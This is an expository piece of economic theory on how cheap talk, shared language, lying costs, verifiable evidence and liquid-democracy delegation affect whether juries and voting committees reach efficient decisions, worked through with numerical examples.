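The solution is s ≈ 0.314. Each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.794 and an innocent one with probability 0.520. Cubing these gives a conviction rate of 50.1% for the guilty and 14.1% for the innocent, so the jury is right 68.0% of the time.

The jurors can do slightly better by playing different roles. If two of them always vote to convict, the third decides alone and is right 70% of the time. If two vote sincerely and one always votes to convict, the jury is also right 70% of the time. Both arrangements are equilibria, and no other strategies do better, since a group with a common goal can't gain by randomizing and every other combination of fixed strategies does worse. Babbling therefore lowers this jury's accuracy by at least 8.4 percentage points, and by 10.4 in the symmetric equilibrium.

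Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument against unanimity in *Convicting the Innocent*. Feddersen explained in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that a juror can block a conviction only when everyone else favors it, and so may reasonably defer to the others despite believing the defendant innocent. He also acknowledged that the paper left out deliberation, and that the voting rule wouldn't matter if jurors first told each other what they knew.

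That concession is true only of honest talk. Coughlan's straw poll adds an equilibrium in which the jurors pool their evidence, but the 1998 equilibrium remains, now preceded by a poll that everyone ignores. A jury that babbles therefore still suffers the inefficiency that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found.

### A jury that heeds only some of its members

This jury also has partly informative equilibria. In one, everyone uses juror 1's report and ignores the other two. After a report of guilt, all three vote to convict. After a report of innocence, jurors 2 and 3 vote according to their own signals, and juror 1 votes to convict anyway, because their vote matters only if both of the others have guilty signals. The jury now convicts 84.7% of guilty defendants and 36.3% of innocent ones, and is right 74.2% of the time.

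Juror 1 does better by reporting honestly. Falsely reporting innocence after a guilty signal would lower the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 61.6%, and falsely reporting guilt after an innocent signal would lower it from 78.4% to at most 70%.

The jury can reach the efficient 78.4% even if juror 3 reports nothing, as long as it heeds jurors 1 and 2. When their reports agree, all three jurors vote accordingly. When the reports conflict, jurors 1 and 2 both vote to convict and juror 3 votes sincerely, so juror 3's signal decides the verdict.

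| Reports the jury heeds | Best chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| Juror 1's | 74.2% |
| Jurors 1 and 2's | 78.4% |
| All three | 78.4% |

So babbling by some members doesn't necessarily make the group's decision worse. The effect depends on whose information can still affect the outcome through voting, and under this rule a single juror with a veto can use their vote to bring in their own information.

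### Larger groups

The loss from babbling under unanimity grows with the number of jurors. The figures below are for the symmetric equilibrium, again with a precision of 0.7 and an even prior.

| Jurors | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Right without talk | Right with pooled signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.1% | 14.1% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| 12 | 52.2% | 20.7% | 65.8% | 92.2% |
| Limit | 53.0% | 22.7% | 65.1% | 100% |

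Without talk, a larger jury has more evidence but makes worse decisions, because a single vote to acquit prevents conviction. A juror who sometimes votes to acquit on an innocent signal does so 7/3 times as often when the defendant is innocent as when the defendant is guilty, because the signal appears 7/3 times as often. Suppose a large jury casts k votes to acquit a guilty defendant on average. It then casts an average of 7k/3 for an innocent one, so it convicts with probability about e^(−k) if the defendant is guilty and e^(−7k/3) if the defendant is innocent. No value of k makes the first probability close to 1 and the second close to 0. Giving jurors different roles doesn't solve the problem for a large jury either, since the best arrangement without talk is right only 70% of the time, whatever the jury's size.

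Any rule short of unanimity behaves differently in a large group. Suppose that conviction takes 80% of the votes. Sincere jurors would hardly ever convict, because only about 70% of them have a guilty signal even when the defendant is guilty. But if jurors with innocent signals vote to convict half the time, about 85% of the jury votes to convict a guilty defendant and about 65% an innocent one. The threshold lies between these shares, and in a large enough jury the actual share is almost always close to the expected one, so the verdict is almost always right. These strategies needn't be an equilibrium, but by McLennan's theorem some equilibrium does at least as well. As the jury grows, the accuracy of that equilibrium tends to 100%, as does that of the pooled signals, so the accuracy lost to babbling shrinks toward zero.

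With precision 0.7, such a probability exists for every threshold below 100%. At 100% none exists, because the two shares reach the threshold at the same point, when everyone always votes to convict.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections with Private Information*, proved a much more general result for voters who differ in their preferences as well as their evidence. In a large electorate, almost all of them ignore their private signals in equilibrium, yet the winner is the candidate who would have won if all voters had been fully informed. Only voters who would be close to indifferent when their ballot matters vote on their evidence, and though they are a tiny share of the electorate, there are still a great many of them. A limit that matters for talk is that elections generally fail to match the fully informed choice if voters are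 uncertain about the distribution of preferences in the electorate. A close race might then reflect what other voters want instead of what they know.

Even where the theorem holds, it describes an electorate that has settled on a good equilibrium, and adding voters does not help if the equilibrium is a bad one.

### When everybody votes A

Dhillon and colleagues write that an inefficient babbling equilibrium always exists. Under majority rule with three or more voters, choosing V to be the equilibrium in which everyone votes A because no single ballot can change the result guarantees this. The group is then right half the time, even if it has a thousand members.

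This equilibrium differs from babbling because the problem comes from how people vote. It exists in votes with no talk, and it can also follow a perfectly informative discussion. All the voters could report honestly, believe each other, conclude that B is almost certainly correct, and still all vote A, because no single voter could prevent A from winning. Conversely, three equally precise voters who babble and then vote sincerely lose nothing.

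Removing weakly dominated strategies affects the two differently. In the vote on its own, it rules out the all-A equilibrium for three voters of equal precision, as it does in the committee with an expert. Each ballot matters only when the other two split, and a split can contain at most one signal's worth of evidence for A, which happens if one of the others always votes B and the other votes sincerely. That evidence can offset a b signal but not outweigh it, so always voting A is never better than voting sincerely and is sometimes worse.

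With five such voters, ruling out weakly dominated strategies does not eliminate the equilibrium in which all five vote A. Suppose two voters always vote B and two vote sincerely. The fifth voter's ballot then matters only when both sincere voters received signal a, and those two signals outweigh the fifth voter's own signal even if it is b. Always voting A is therefore the fifth voter's only best reply, so no other strategy weakly dominates it. The all-A equilibrium is right 50% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the equilibrium in which everyone votes sincerely.

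Under unanimity, the corresponding failure is a jury whose members always vote to acquit. Ruling it out takes two rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. Always acquitting survives the first round because it is the best reply for a juror whose two colleagues vote perversely, convicting on innocent signals and acquitting on guilty ones. That round removes the perverse strategy, which sincere voting weakly dominates. A colleague's vote to convict can then never be evidence of innocence, so a juror with a guilty signal does at least as well by voting to convict, and always acquitting becomes weakly dominated. Sincere voting and always convicting both survive, so the equilibria worth 68% and 70% remain.

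Babbling is harder to rule out, because no message is weakly dominated. After an a signal, sending "a" would weakly dominate sending "b" only if it were at least as good however the others responded, but "b" is better if they read the messages in reverse. Ignoring messages is not weakly dominated either. If their colleagues speak at random and then vote sincerely, voters 2 and 3 each do best by voting sincerely whatever they hear, and any departure lowers the committee's accuracy below 74.4%.

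Ruling out weakly dominated strategies excludes fewer votes once voters can talk. Among three voters with equally precise signals, one who has a b signal but hears two credible reports of a should vote A if the others split. Listeners could take any pair of messages to mean two a signals, so a plan to vote A regardless of the reports is no longer weakly dominated.

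## Why truthful talk depends on how listeners read messages

Dhillon and colleagues accept that voters with common values can reach the efficient outcome by talking, but in their conclusion they object to what the voters must believe about each other for this to happen. A strong enough expert should vote sincerely whatever the others do, but the expert's best message depends on how the others interpret it. Even an expert who knows the state for certain, and whom everybody recognizes as an expert, should say "a" in state a only if the listeners will take "a" to mean a.

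A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies leaves a single outcome. Dhillon and colleagues claim that this procedure never leads to the efficient outcome when voters use cheap talk.

### An honest expert whom the others read backward

We can check the claim in the committee of three, where the members have precisions 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Only the expert's report affects the efficient decision, so suppose that only the expert speaks. The expert says "a" or "b", and then all three vote. The expert always votes sincerely, but may either report the signal truthfully or say the opposite. A literal listener votes for the alternative the expert names, and an inverting listener votes for the other one. The group is then right with these probabilities:

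| | Both listeners literal | One literal, one inverting | Both inverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tells the truth | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Expert says the opposite | 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column the two listeners vote for opposite options, so the expert's ballot decides. In the 20% cells both listeners vote against the expert's signal, so the committee is right only when that signal is wrong. If the expert were perfectly informed, the 80% cells would become 100% and the 20% cells would become 0%, so an honest expert facing two listeners who read messages as their opposite would lead the committee to the wrong answer every time.

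It's tempting to dismiss the inverting listeners as irrational, but they are responding correctly to an expert who says the opposite. That expert is in turn responding correctly to them. Being a best reply isn't quite enough to survive the removal of weakly dominated strategies, because a dominated strategy can tie for best, but each of the four plans is the only best reply to some belief:

- Suppose the expert thinks that both listeners probably invert, but that perhaps only one does. The first possibility makes saying the opposite strictly better than telling the truth. The second makes a sincere ballot strictly better than any other, because the expert's ballot then decides.
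- Suppose voter 2 expects the expert to say the opposite and expects voter 3 to be literal. An expert with signal a says "b" and votes A, voter 3 votes B, and voter 2 breaks the tie. The expert's signal is stronger than voter 2's, so voter 2 should vote A, against the expert's word.

The same reasoning, with the words "a" and "b" swapped throughout, supports the honest expert and the literal listener. The beliefs involve only these four plans, so all four survive every round of removal.

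The result holds beyond this committee because it follows from a symmetry. Cheap-talk messages matter only through how listeners respond to them, so swapping two messages in every speaker's plan and every listener's response leaves the game unchanged. If each round of elimination removes every weakly dominated strategy, it must therefore either remove both a truthful plan and the same plan with the messages swapped, or keep both. If both remain, listeners can't know which one a speaker is using.

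The word "never" needs a qualification. If two voters both know the state for certain, they will vote correctly whatever they say to each other, so removing dominated strategies gives the efficient outcome. The claim holds when the group needs the messages to vote correctly.

### The beliefs that make honesty the best choice

In the committee of three, the expert's message changes the result only if both listeners read it the same way. Honesty is therefore better when both are more likely to read the message literally than to read it as its opposite. If each listener independently reads it literally with probability r, the expert should be honest whenever r is above one half.

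To interpret a message, a listener needs a belief about the expert's honesty. Suppose voter 2 had to decide alone, and thought the expert honest with probability p and otherwise certain to report the opposite of their signal. After hearing "a", voter 2 would assign state a a probability of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) from the message alone. To outweigh a contrary signal of precision 0.6, this probability has to exceed 0.6, so p must be above two thirds.

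In the committee, voter 2 must also consider how voter 3 reads the expert's announcement. If voter 3 believes it and votes accordingly, voter 2's ballot matters only when the expert votes against the announcement. Voter 2 then has to judge whether the announcement or the expert's ballot was the mistake.

These first-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what someone will do, are enough to make honesty and literal reading optimal, but they need a justification. The expert can expect literal listeners because the expert believes that the listeners expect honesty, which is a second-order belief, or a belief about a belief. The listeners can expect honesty because they believe that the expert expects literal listeners. This chain can continue through third-order and fourth-order beliefs without ever reaching one that follows from rationality alone. An equally consistent chain supports an expert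 who says the opposite to listeners who invert what they hear. Even if everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, either chain remains possible.

Voter 2 has to assume much less to predict that the expert will vote sincerely than to predict truthful talk. Voter 2 only has to believe that the expert is rational, and Dhillon and colleagues base their case for delegation on this.

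### Messages with a literal meaning

Members of real committees already share a language, and Farrell and Rabin think this matters a great deal. In their example, a firm must choose a job for Sally. She could use a code in which "swordfish" stands for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and as long as the firm understood the code, this would be an equilibrium. It would also be an equilibrium for her to say her ability is low when it is high, and high when it is low. But Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language start with the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, listeners understand cheap talk even when they don't believe it.

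Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turned this view into a test for equilibria. The test concerns a neologism, a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium under examination but that listeners would understand if they heard it. It has the form "my type is in K", where a speaker's type is what that speaker privately knows and K is a set of types. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, give the two conditions that make it credible:

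- Every type in K would strictly gain, compared with the equilibrium, if listeners believed the message.
- No type outside K would gain.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

Suppose the expert babbles and all three members then vote sincerely, so the committee is right 74.4% of the time. Now suppose the expert has signal a and sends a new message, or neologism, saying "my signal really is a". If the others believe it, they vote A, and the committee is right 80% of the time. An expert with signal b would not want to send it, because the committee would then be right only 20% of the time. The neologism is therefore credible, and this babbling equilibrium fails Farrell's test. If the listeners instead abstain after the babbling, the committee is already right 80% of the time, no neologism can improve on that, and the equilibrium passes the test.

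In costly signaling games, game theorists often narrow down the equilibria by restricting what listeners may infer from a message that nobody was expected to send. Chen, Kartik and Sobel explain in *Selecting Cheap Talk Equilibria* that this method rules nothing out in cheap talk, because any equilibrium outcome can also arise in an equilibrium where speakers use every message. Farrell therefore had to assume, for his test, that an unused message is always available and that listeners believe what it says.

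In some games no equilibrium passes this test. In the Crawford and Sobel example with b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose a sender announces that t is above 0.633. A receiver who believes this chooses 0.817, the middle of that range. A sender at exactly 0.633 wants 0.733, which is halfway between 0.65 and 0.817, so only senders with t above 0.633 gain from being believed. The two-interval equilibrium therefore fails the test, and so does babbling.

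Farrell's test doesn't always favor informative equilibria either. In another example of Farrell and Rabin's, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm can hire her for one task, or as a manager who chooses between them. If she reveals the right task, she earns 2. If she reveals nothing, she becomes the manager and earns 3. The revealing equilibrium survives only if the firm interprets "I won't tell you" as a claim that a particular task is the right one. Voters with common values don't face this problem, since no member gains from keeping the group ignorant.

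Lai and Lim tested the idea with two games of this kind. Senders earned 20 points on average if they revealed their type and 30 if the receiver learned nothing. With an uninformed receiver, both types earned 30 in the first game. In the second, one type earned 50 and the other 10, so they would not both want to withhold the information. Subjects played the fully revealing equilibrium more often in the second game, where it was neologism-proof. This supports Farrell's view that people consider a speaker's motives for sending an unexpected message. But the subjects shared a language, so the experiment with meaningful messages doesn't show that the neologism-proofness test would work without one.

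For the committee's problem, the main weakness of Farrell's approach is that it starts from an equilibrium. It compares what the speaker gets from being believed with what the speaker would get otherwise, and the second is secure only if the others keep playing that equilibrium. An honest expert with two listeners who invert the messages isn't in an equilibrium. Lai and Lim also point out that Farrell's test leaves the meaning of messages used in equilibrium arbitrary. An expert who says "b" to mean a, to listeners who know this, passes the test because the committee is right 80% of the time.

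### Reasoning from a shared language

Rabin (1990), in *Communication between rational agents*, assumed that players are rational but not that they play an equilibrium. He also assumed that they have a rich language and believe a message when they can see that the speaker has good reason to be truthful. The committee's expert is an easy case, because listeners who believe a true report do as well as they possibly can, and the expert never wants them to believe a false one. Rabin's approach predicts less where interests conflict. Lo (2006), in *Common Knowledge of Language and Iterative Admissibility in Cheap Talk Games*, notes that every equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model survives it, including babbling.

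Lo made the assumption about language apply to the listener, then asked which strategies survive repeated removal of weakly dominated ones. In her example, a pirate is looking for treasure that lies to the west with probability 2/3 and to the east otherwise. A witch who knows where it is says "west" or "east", and both gain if he finds it. The pirate can always go west, always go east, follow her advice, or do the opposite. Without a shared language, removing weakly dominated strategies rules out only the plan of always going east.

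Now suppose both know that the pirate won't do the opposite of what the witch says. If the treasure is in the west, saying "west" is at least as good for her as saying "east", and better if he follows her advice. She therefore tells the truth. Knowing this, he follows her advice and always finds the treasure.

The argument needs both the assumption about language and the removal of weakly dominated strategies. The assumption about language on its own doesn't rule out the pirate ignoring the witch. Removing only strictly dominated strategies wouldn't help, because a witch who is sure he'll ignore her doesn't care what she says. Removing weakly dominated strategies amounts to assuming that she allows for some chance that he is listening.

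The argument carries over to our committee. We assume that hearing "a" never makes a listener less inclined to vote A than hearing "b" would, so saying "a" can only add votes for A. An expert with signal a wants A to win whatever the listeners' signals are, since state a still has a 64% probability even if both of their signals are b. Lying is therefore weakly dominated. In the second round of elimination, voters 2 and 3 know that the expert reports truthfully. Voter 2 should side with the expert if voter 3 votes against the expert, and otherwise siding with the expert does no harm. After two rounds, the committee is right 80% of the time, whichever of the remaining strategies the voters use.

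This requires only two levels of knowledge about language. The expert must know that neither listener inverts messages, and the listeners must know that the expert knows this. The chain of beliefs is no longer endless because it now has a starting point.

Dhillon and colleagues' conclusion about the committee of three thus depends on treating the messages "a" and "b" as interchangeable. If the voters share a language and know they do, the game in which an expert of this strength and two other voters talk is dominance solvable.

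The same guarantee doesn't hold for larger or more evenly matched committees. Consider five voters with precision 0.7, where only voter 1 speaks and has signal a. Voter 1 votes A, voter 3 always votes A, voter 4 always votes B and voter 5 votes sincerely. Voter 2 votes A after an a signal, but takes voter 1's advice after a b signal. Voter 1's message changes the result only if voters 2 and 5 both have b signals. State b is then 70% likely, so voter 1 should say "b", even though voter 1's signal is a and voter 2 understands the message. Truthful reporting doesn't weakly dominate lying here, so the first step of the argument fails. The expert in the committee of three doesn't face this problem because no combination of the others' signals would change the expert's mind.

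Lo also found a problem with giving language so much weight. In one game whose only equilibrium is babbling, the receiver still responds to the message in the only outcome her procedure leaves, sometimes with an action that isn't the best one given what the message reveals. She proposed a second procedure that requires the receiver to respond sensibly to each message.

Streb and Torrens, in *Meaningful Talk*, build literal meaning into the definition of equilibrium. Their listener either takes a message in its ordinary sense or ignores it, so inverted codes can't arise. To deal with ignored messages, they let the sender choose the equilibrium if every type of sender is willing to play the same one. Our expert would choose to be heard whichever the signal, because 80% is better than 74.4%. But this also assumes that the listeners will go along with the expert's choice.

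### Learning a code by using it

An agreed meaning might also develop through practice. Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary stability in games of communication*, asked which outcomes last when successful behavior spreads. They found that stable outcomes exist and are efficient when speaker and listener have the same goal. They also showed that an outcome with no communication fails a related test of stability when the goals are only partly shared.

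Babbling could break down among many committees like this one, even if they all start by ignoring their experts and voting sincerely. Since nobody is listening, an expert loses nothing by getting into the habit of saying "a" after signal a. Once enough experts have this habit, a single listener who starts to follow the expert's word raises the committee's accuracy from 74.4% to 80%, because the expert's choice then always gets at least two votes. Others can copy that listener. This would work equally well if the experts got into the habit of saying "b" after signal a.

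Evolution therefore explains why groups that play repeatedly develop some useful code, but not which one. A jury that meets once can't learn a code by trial and error. If its members learned different codes elsewhere, they could end up in a 20% cell.

Lai and Lim also ran games with symbols that had no meaning at the start. Over repeated rounds, senders and receivers in most groups developed distinct meanings for two symbols, a step that a shared language makes unnecessary. Behavior varied more between groups than it did with ordinary words.

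### A cost of lying

The symmetry between truth and falsehood also breaks if the expert dislikes lying. Suppose the expert gets 1 if the committee is right, as before, but loses c for a false report. If the listeners ignore the expert, an expert who must say something will tell the truth to avoid losing c. The message is then informative, so a listener who was voting sincerely does better by following it. Babbling followed by sincere voting is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If the expert may stay silent without penalty, however, the equilibrium returns, with silence in place of babbling.

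A small penalty c for lying does not prevent misreading. When two listeners invert the expert's message, lying raises the chance of a correct decision from 20% to 80%. Honesty is therefore the better choice against every kind of listener only if c exceeds 0.6, more than half the value of a correct decision. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, studied an even weaker preference for honesty, one that always ranks below material payoff. In the committee, it matters only when truth and falsehood lead to equally good decisions, so it also leaves the inverted code in place.

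The best-known analysis of lying costs, Kartik's (2008) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who gains if the receiver overestimates the sender's type, and whose costs rise with the size of the lie. These costs might come from audits that sometimes catch false reports, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. Kartik found that almost every type of sender exaggerates. Low types still reveal themselves, because the receiver knows how much to discount their claims, but the highest types have no room left to exaggerate and send the same messages as each other. As the cost grows very large, the sender comes close to telling the truth. As it shrinks toward zero, the exaggeration becomes extreme and many more types send the same messages.

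Kartik used the same model to compare talking with delegating. Without lying costs, a decision-maker prefers cheap talk to handing the decision to an informed agent only if their conflict of interest is large enough. In Kartik's leading example, if lying is costly enough, communication can be better than delegation whatever the size of the conflict. That comparison depends on the agent being biased, but the committee's expert has no bias, so lying costs would instead have to make up for listeners misunderstanding a well-meaning expert.

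### Evidence that listeners can check

Suppose now that each signal is a document that its holder can show or withhold but can't forge. Models of this kind are called verifiable disclosure games, and Kartik traces them to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

In the committee of three, voters don't need beliefs about what a message means if the expert can show a document. Once the expert has shown a document that supports a, voter 2 knows the expert's signal. Even if voter 3's signal favors b, the probability of state a is still at least 64%, so voting A is at least as good for voter 2 as any other ballot and sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to voter 3, so the first round of removal leaves both of them voting A. In the second round, the expert shows the document, because showing it guarantees an efficient decision and holding it back risks a majority against A. The committee is then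 right 80% of the time.

Checkable evidence can also reveal a sender's information when interests conflict. Suppose a sender always wants the receiver to think that the sender's type is high. The highest type will show the evidence, so the receiver can infer from silence that the type isn't the highest. The next-highest type then has a reason to disclose, and the same reasoning applies to each lower type in turn, until all except perhaps the lowest have disclosed. Kartik notes that with a large conflict of interest, cheap talk conveys nothing while verifiable disclosure reveals everything.

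Voters can show each other only some kinds of evidence. They can pass around a lab result or a bank statement, but usually not a witness's manner or an engineer's sense that a design won't work. A group that could examine all the evidence would have much less need of experts' reports. A document may show what a test found but not how reliable the test is. When several members' evidence matters, the committee may still have to guess what evidence is held by members who show nothing, so the two-round argument doesn't automatically extend beyond the strong expert.

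### Believed messages and the vote that follows

Even when voters believe honest reports, there is still an equilibrium in which everybody votes for the wrong alternative. After full disclosure, one round of removing weakly dominated strategies excludes this equilibrium, because voting for the likelier alternative is best whenever a voter's ballot can change the outcome.

If the members haven't shared all their evidence, several reasonable ways of voting may remain. When voters 2 and 3 learn nothing from the expert, they are back where they were without talk, with 74.4% if they both vote sincerely, 80% if they both abstain and 70% if one does each. They might solve this by talking about how they will vote, instead of about their signals. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such an announcement:

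- It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. If voter 3 believes that voter 2 will abstain, voter 3 abstains too, and voter 2 then does best by abstaining.
- It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If voter 2 secretly meant to vote sincerely, convincing voter 3 otherwise would lower the group's chance from 74.4% to 70%.

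"I'll abstain" passes both tests. Announcements between voters with common values generally pass the second, because a listener who knows what the speaker will do chooses the response that is best for both of them.

In Lo, *Language and Coordination Games*, two people with conflicting payoffs each decide whether to invest. Both get 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does. If only one invests, that person loses 1 and the other gains 1. The sender wants the receiver to invest whether or not the sender plans to, so "I'm going to invest" isn't self-signaling. Lo found that even with a shared language, removing weakly dominated strategies doesn't exclude the outcome in which neither invests. But when announcements pass both tests, her result guarantees that the players coordinate on the equilibrium the sender likes best. If only voter 2 speaks, only to voter 3, and both choose among voting sincerely,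 abstaining, always voting A and always voting B, that equilibrium is one of the 80% arrangements.

Two voters who announce their plans at the same time can still fail to coordinate. Suppose voter 2 says "I'll always vote A" while voter 3 says "I'll abstain". If both keep their word, the committee is right 65% of the time. If each adjusts to what the other said, voter 2 abstains and voter 3 always votes B, and the committee is again right 65% of the time. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction, and they expect people with the same goal to sort it out if they can talk for long enough. In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) study equilibria in which listeners believe a speaker whenever they can, and also find that the timing of communication affects what credible talk can achieve.

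### Does a common language make the problem unimportant?

When the expert's report is a plain "a" or "b", the risk that listeners misunderstand the language is remote, and in the committee of three they would have to misread often for talk to do harm. If each listener independently reads the expert's word correctly with probability r and otherwise inverts it, misreading changes the committee's decision only when both invert, so its accuracy with an honest expert is 0.8 − 0.6(1 − r)². This beats sincere voting without talk if r is above about 70%. If the two listeners always make the same mistake, r has to be above about 91%. Adult speakers of one language should pass either threshold comfortably. Farrell and Rabin's objection therefore seems right about inverted messages, and Lo's argument shows that it doesn't require giving up dominance reasoning.

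The harder cases are less obvious failures of shared language. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2013) let each person privately know which messages they can use and understand. They focused on people with the same goals and found that communication generally remains possible. But it can suffer badly even when everyone knows that everyone's command of the language is adequate, because a listener may be unable to tell whether a speaker chose a word because of the facts or for lack of a better one.

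Speakers and listeners with perfectly aligned preferences can fail to communicate efficiently if they are unsure what the other knows. In *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018), both know that the speaker has enough messages to convey everything relevant, but each may doubt that the other knows this. That doubt can make an efficient outcome impossible in equilibrium. Efficiency becomes attainable again if the speaker has many more messages than the situation seems to need. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) adds a pre-existing language to the standard model and likewise finds that predictions depend on how far the players share it.

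This problem is most likely to arise when committee members have to convey how strong their evidence is. Suppose that nobody knows the expert's precision in advance, and the expert says "I'm fairly sure it's a", meaning a probability of 80%. If the other two take "fairly sure" to mean 60%, they give all three signals equal weight and go with the majority, and the committee is right 74.4% of the time, just as if nobody had spoken. This error lowers the committee's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 60 for a complete inversion, but it is far easier to make, even when every member is quite certain that they all speak the same language. A voter who delegates to the expert doesn't need to interpret "fairly sure", because the voting rules determine what a delegated ballot does, but still needs some reason to think that the expert is the better judge.

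## How delegation reaches the efficient outcome

Dhillon and colleagues trace liquid democracy, a voting system built on delegation, to a 1969 proposal by Miller. Pirate parties in Europe have used it, and some American mutual funds, including BlackRock's and Vanguard's, similarly let investors vote themselves or leave the vote to the fund's managers.

### The delegation game

In the model, each voter receives a signal and then votes A, votes B, abstains, or names another voter as delegate. Everyone chooses at the same time. A delegate casts every ballot they hold the same way as their own. If the delegate has also delegated, all of these ballots go to the next person.

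Delegates don't learn the signals of the people who chose them, or even how many ballots they hold. A delegated ballot therefore gives the delegate's decision more weight without giving the delegate any more evidence.

Delegations can also form a circle, as when voter 2 names voter 3 and voter 3 names voter 2. Dhillon and colleagues count all the ballots in a circle as abstentions, but note that their main results don't depend on this rule. Circles are less harmful on real platforms, according to *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026), because all of a circle's ballots count as long as one member votes directly.

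### Two rounds of elimination in the committee of three

In this example, the expert has precision 0.8 and voters 2 and 3 each have precision 0.6. The first round of elimination removes strategies that are weakly dominated when the others may use any strategy.

Without delegation, sincere voting is weakly dominant for the expert because the others' signals can never outweigh the expert's. It is still weakly dominant with delegation. However many ballots the expert ends up holding, casting them sincerely is the surest way to get the alternative the expert wants, since abstaining wastes them and a delegate might cast them for the other side.

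In the second round, voters 2 and 3 take the expert's sincere vote as given. If voter 2 delegates to the expert, the expert controls at least two of the three ballots and decides the result. The committee is then right 80% of the time, the efficient outcome, whatever voter 3 does. The probabilities below add delegation to the earlier table for this committee.

| Voter 2's choice | Voter 3 sincere | Voter 3 abstains | Voter 3 always A | Voter 3 delegates to expert |
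|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 74.4% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Abstains | 70% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Always A | 70% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Delegates to voter 3 | 60% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Delegates to expert | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For voter 2, delegating to the expert is never worse than any other choice, and it is strictly better than all of them if voter 3 votes sincerely. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant for voter 2 and, by the same reasoning, for voter 3. After two rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies, each member has one strategy left.

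Abstaining can also produce 80%, but only if voter 3 abstains or delegates too. A single delegation is enough, so voter 2 can delegate without forming any opinion about voter 3.

The order in which we remove weakly dominated strategies can affect which strategies are left. Dhillon and colleagues cite a result of Marx and Swinkels to argue that the order doesn't matter in voting games like this one, where voters have strict preferences between the alternatives.

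The argument depends on both rounds because the delegation game also has bad Nash equilibria. Suppose the expert and voter 3 both delegate to voter 2, who votes sincerely. The committee is then right 60% of the time, and nobody can improve on this alone. The expert could take back one ballot, but voter 2 would still hold two. If voter 2 delegated to the expert, the delegations would form a circle and a coin toss would decide. The first round rules out this equilibrium because the expert gives up a ballot that the expert should cast.

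### A vote with partisans, with and without delegation

The committee of three has no partisans, and its members can at least reach 80% by having voters 2 and 3 abstain. In a second example from Dhillon and colleagues, abstention isn't enough. Nine people vote:

- three A-partisans
- one B-partisan
- one expert who knows the state for certain
- four ordinary voters, who want the correct outcome but aren't certain of the state

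The partisans always vote for their own side, and the expert, who knows which alternative is correct, votes for it. These are weakly dominant strategies with or without delegation, so only the four ordinary voters have a decision to make. If they all abstain, A wins in both states, by four votes to one in state a and by three to two in state b. With an even prior, the group is therefore right half the time.

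Without delegation, the ordinary voters have to cancel the A-partisans' lead of two votes so that the expert can break the tie. Two of them could always vote B while the other two abstain, in which case the correct option wins four to three in each state. Or three could always vote B and one always vote A. Either way, voters in identical positions have to take different roles, and nothing in the game determines who takes which.

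If each of the four always votes A, always votes B or abstains, there are 81 combinations, and only ten of them let the expert decide. If each tosses a coin to choose between abstaining and always voting B, the group is right 81% of the time. If they all vote sincerely with a precision of 0.6, it is right 72% of the time.

Each ordinary voter's best choice depends on how far the other three offset the partisans' lead. The columns of the next table show the number of votes for B from those three minus the number for A.

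| The fourth voter's choice | Net 1 for B | Net 2 for B | Net 3 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Abstains | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Always B | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Delegates to expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the last row, each of the three choices is the only best reply in one of the columns, so none is weakly dominated and elimination stops. With the last row, the fourth voter can delegate to the expert instead of guessing. The expert always casts a delegated ballot for the correct alternative, and an additional vote for that alternative can never make it less likely to win.

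Delegation is therefore weakly dominant for all four. If they all delegate, the expert casts five votes, and the correct alternative wins by eight to one in state a and by six to three in state b. If any three of them delegate, the group still chooses correctly whatever the fourth does.

Free choice of delegate matters because a fixed set of representatives may leave out the expert. Dhillon and colleagues also consider such a fixed set. If it contains an A-partisan, a B-partisan and the expert, the ordinary voters can all choose the expert, and the outcome is the same as with free delegation. If an ordinary voter replaces the expert in the set, the other ordinary voters again have to offset the partisans' votes themselves, and elimination again leaves more than one possible outcome.

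### How general the result is

Dhillon and colleagues generalize the example in their Proposition 5. Call voters who aren't partisans truth-seekers. Let E be the number of truth-seekers who know the state for certain, U the number who don't, and L the difference in size between the two partisan camps. The game with delegation is dominance solvable, and its solution is the efficient outcome, if

- E is at least 1,
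- U is at least E + L + 1, and
- neither partisan camp, together with the E perfect experts, makes up more than half of all voters.

The third condition follows from the second. If n is the size of the larger camp, the electorate has 2n − L + E + U members, so n + E is at most half the electorate exactly when U is at least E + L. In the example E is 1, L is 2 and U is 4, so the second condition holds, but it would fail if U were 3.

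The second condition ensures that an ordinary voter's ballot can matter in either state. When it fails, voters may not need delegation. Suppose there are four A-partisans, no B-partisans, one perfect expert and four ordinary voters. In state a, the partisans and the expert give A five of the nine votes, so the ordinary voters can affect the result only in state b. Each of them should therefore vote B, and the group then always chooses correctly.

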